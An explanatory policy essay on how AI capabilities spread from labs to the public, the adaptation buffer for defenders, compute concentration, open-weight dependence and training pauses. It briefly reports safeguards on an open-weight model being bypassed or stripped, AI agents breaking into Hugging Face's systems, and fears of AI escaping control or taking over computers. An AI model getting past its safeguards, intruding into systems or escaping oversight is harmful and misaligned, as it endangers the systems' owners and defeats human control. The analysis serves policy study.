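A new capability usually reaches people in stages, and the developer loses some control at each one.

| Stage | Who can use the capability | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | The developer's staff | Decide whether to release it at all |
| Selected customers | Organisations the developer has chosen | Watch how they use it and end their access |
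| Public access | Anyone with an account | Refuse requests, block accounts or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Enforce the licence, but not recall the copies |
| Ordinary hardware | Anyone with a good home computer | Very little, and no hosting company can watch for misuse |

Advanced hacking ability went through most of these stages in 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted to give them a head start before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

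Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3, on 14 August, but at first offered it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, says that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. But GLM-5.3 was generally available by the time Fasano and colleagues published their tests on 29 September, less than seven weeks after the announcement.

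Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. But anyone who runs the weights on their own chips can leave out the screening and monitoring, because only the effects of the training are in the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

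GLM-5.3 was still behind the best closed models. The security research firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The last stage, getting a capability to run on consumer hardware, can take longer. The policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later, though she doesn't give a calculation. Epoch AI's estimate for consumer graphics cards was under a year, but it relies on benchmarks, which may overstate what small models can do.

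A capability can also skip stages as it spreads. Stable Diffusion went from its developers to home computers in a single release. Pilz and colleagues warn that a competitor, a government or a terrorist group might steal a lab's weights, which would immediately give outsiders a secret model. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large developer. The first version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could help somebody design a weapon.

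Unless developers test a model thoroughly before releasing it, they may learn of a dangerous ability only after the public has the model.

### Is the lag long enough to prepare defences?

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

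Toner developed the idea in response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. Toner thinks this confuses two policy targets. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to keep everyone from getting AI that could help a novice attack the power grid, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute to reach every year.

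Supporters of strict controls often compare them to nuclear nonproliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy, continued investment and even military confrontation. They were somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controls on the spread of AI become less practical as the number of advanced developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones.

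Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by waiting before they publish weights, and better forecasts can make it start earlier. For example, some labs run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, so health agencies can begin preparing before the danger is widespread. Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, adding AI-based defences to widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity and offers these only as examples.

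Project Glasswing is the best evidence that defenders can use such a buffer. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. The number of vulnerabilities found therefore doesn't measure how much safer the software became in the five months before Fasano and colleagues reported similar abilities in GLM-5.3.

Five months may be enough to search important programs for flaws, but it is much too short to replace a water company's old control systems or build vaccine factories. In some fields, defenders may need more than time. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a treatment for a toxin somebody designed with a weaker one. Toner accepts that a buffer might be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

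In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models published in November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that nobody can still assume these models are safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. They based this partly on the comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. However, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking tests. The evidence therefore shows that a lag of about six months offers little safety, but not that the lag has disappeared.

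Attackers may not need the best open-weight model. Over a few days in late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CAISI had recently judged a different model, GLM-5.3, to be the best open-weight model at hacking. It isn't clear how much of the attack depended on AI.

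An adaptation buffer is meant to protect against misuse. It is much less help if an AI system escapes its developer's control, because that can happen inside the lab before anyone else has the model. For this reason, Toner limits the argument for adaptation to misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

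### Concentrated power and open weights

A long lag gives defenders more time, but it also means only a few companies have the most capable systems. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that these companies can become a kind of private government. A company that controls an essential service can decide what research its customers may do, how long it keeps their data and whose account it closes. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, don't know how it makes decisions and have no way to appeal.

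Marciniak's article reviews other research and doesn't measure how often this happens. Marciniak also accepts that large companies can provide reliable tools to many people, and that concentration doesn't by itself violate anyone's rights. The argument is strongest where one company controls several things that customers need. A business might store its data with a cloud provider, use the same company's AI model in its office software and train its staff on both. Switching models would then be difficult even if a competitor's was just as good.

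Open-weight models limit this power because customers can turn to one that is only months behind. They still need somewhere to run it, though, and the largest cloud companies own most AI chips. The leading labs' share of computing power is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

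20% × (4/3)^t,

which comes to 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast.

The House chairmen are more worried about dependence on Chinese developers. They compare open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but many small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from.

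Some American companies already rely on these models. Each day, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer for them. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

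*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. DoorDash gave a milder estimate of six months to replace one model built into a larger system. Replacing the models across the economy could take longer, especially if companies don't know which products contain them.

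Open weights can also make customers less dependent on a model's developer. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its terms or goes out of business. A customer of a closed model has no copy to keep using. In July, an open-weight model helped Hugging Face when closed models refused its requests.

Downloading a model doesn't guarantee access to its next version. The next version may come with commercial terms like those in Kimi K3's licence, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A company might then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and making a costly switch to another. The chairmen also worry that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. Running the model on the customer's own servers doesn't remove that risk.

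The chairmen propose building American models that companies can download and adapt, since they found no American open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones in price and performance. That would reduce dependence on China but not the risk of hacking. The chairmen say the safeguards on GLM-5.3 can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, and criminals could do the same to an equally capable American model if its weights were public.

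### What would change the lag

Export controls lengthen the lag if they leave followers with fewer chips. Secrecy and defences against distillation also lengthen it, because followers have to find more of the improvements themselves. Publishing weights or methods shortens the lag, and stealing them would too.

Faster progress also shortens the lag, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. If g rose from 9 to 27, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind instead of 13, though it would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

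The leading labs' compute growth may slow, because once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI compute, they can't keep growing faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that companies would then have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres every year to keep the labs' compute growing fourfold. If the labs slowed and smaller developers kept growing at their current rate, the lag would begin to shrink.

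A leading company can also choose to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

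The delay probably sets dangerous capabilities back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated a median setback of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January.

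Amodei has also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
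| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They also assume that labs apply the rule consistently. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A pause in training by the leader has a different effect from a delay in release. If the leader stops training for six months while its followers carry on, it reaches the next dangerous capability six months late, but a follower that works independently reaches it on the original date. The leader's head start shrinks by six months, and the capability becomes widely available as soon as it would have without the pause. If the followers depend on distilling the leader's newest models, the pause slows them down too.

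Suppose instead that the leader trains the model on time but waits six months to release it. The leader's staff and selected partners can study the capability and prepare defences, while competitors can't distil the model's answers. The danger is that a few people inside the lab then have a powerful system that outsiders can't examine. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees, which would partly address this.

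Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In an earlier essay, from September, Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the time on alignment. Anthropic would coordinate with other American companies, keep the export controls and seek an agreement with China.

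Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

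How long the leading developers could sustain a pause alone depends on how fast the others progress. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. If the others' effective compute kept growing threefold a year, developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up after about two years, and those with a hundredth after about four. Their progress would probably be slower if the leaders also stopped their research, because the others would have fewer new methods to copy and no new models to distil. For a longer pause, the other developers would have to agree too, and Pilz and colleagues think it might also require strict worldwide oversight of computing power.
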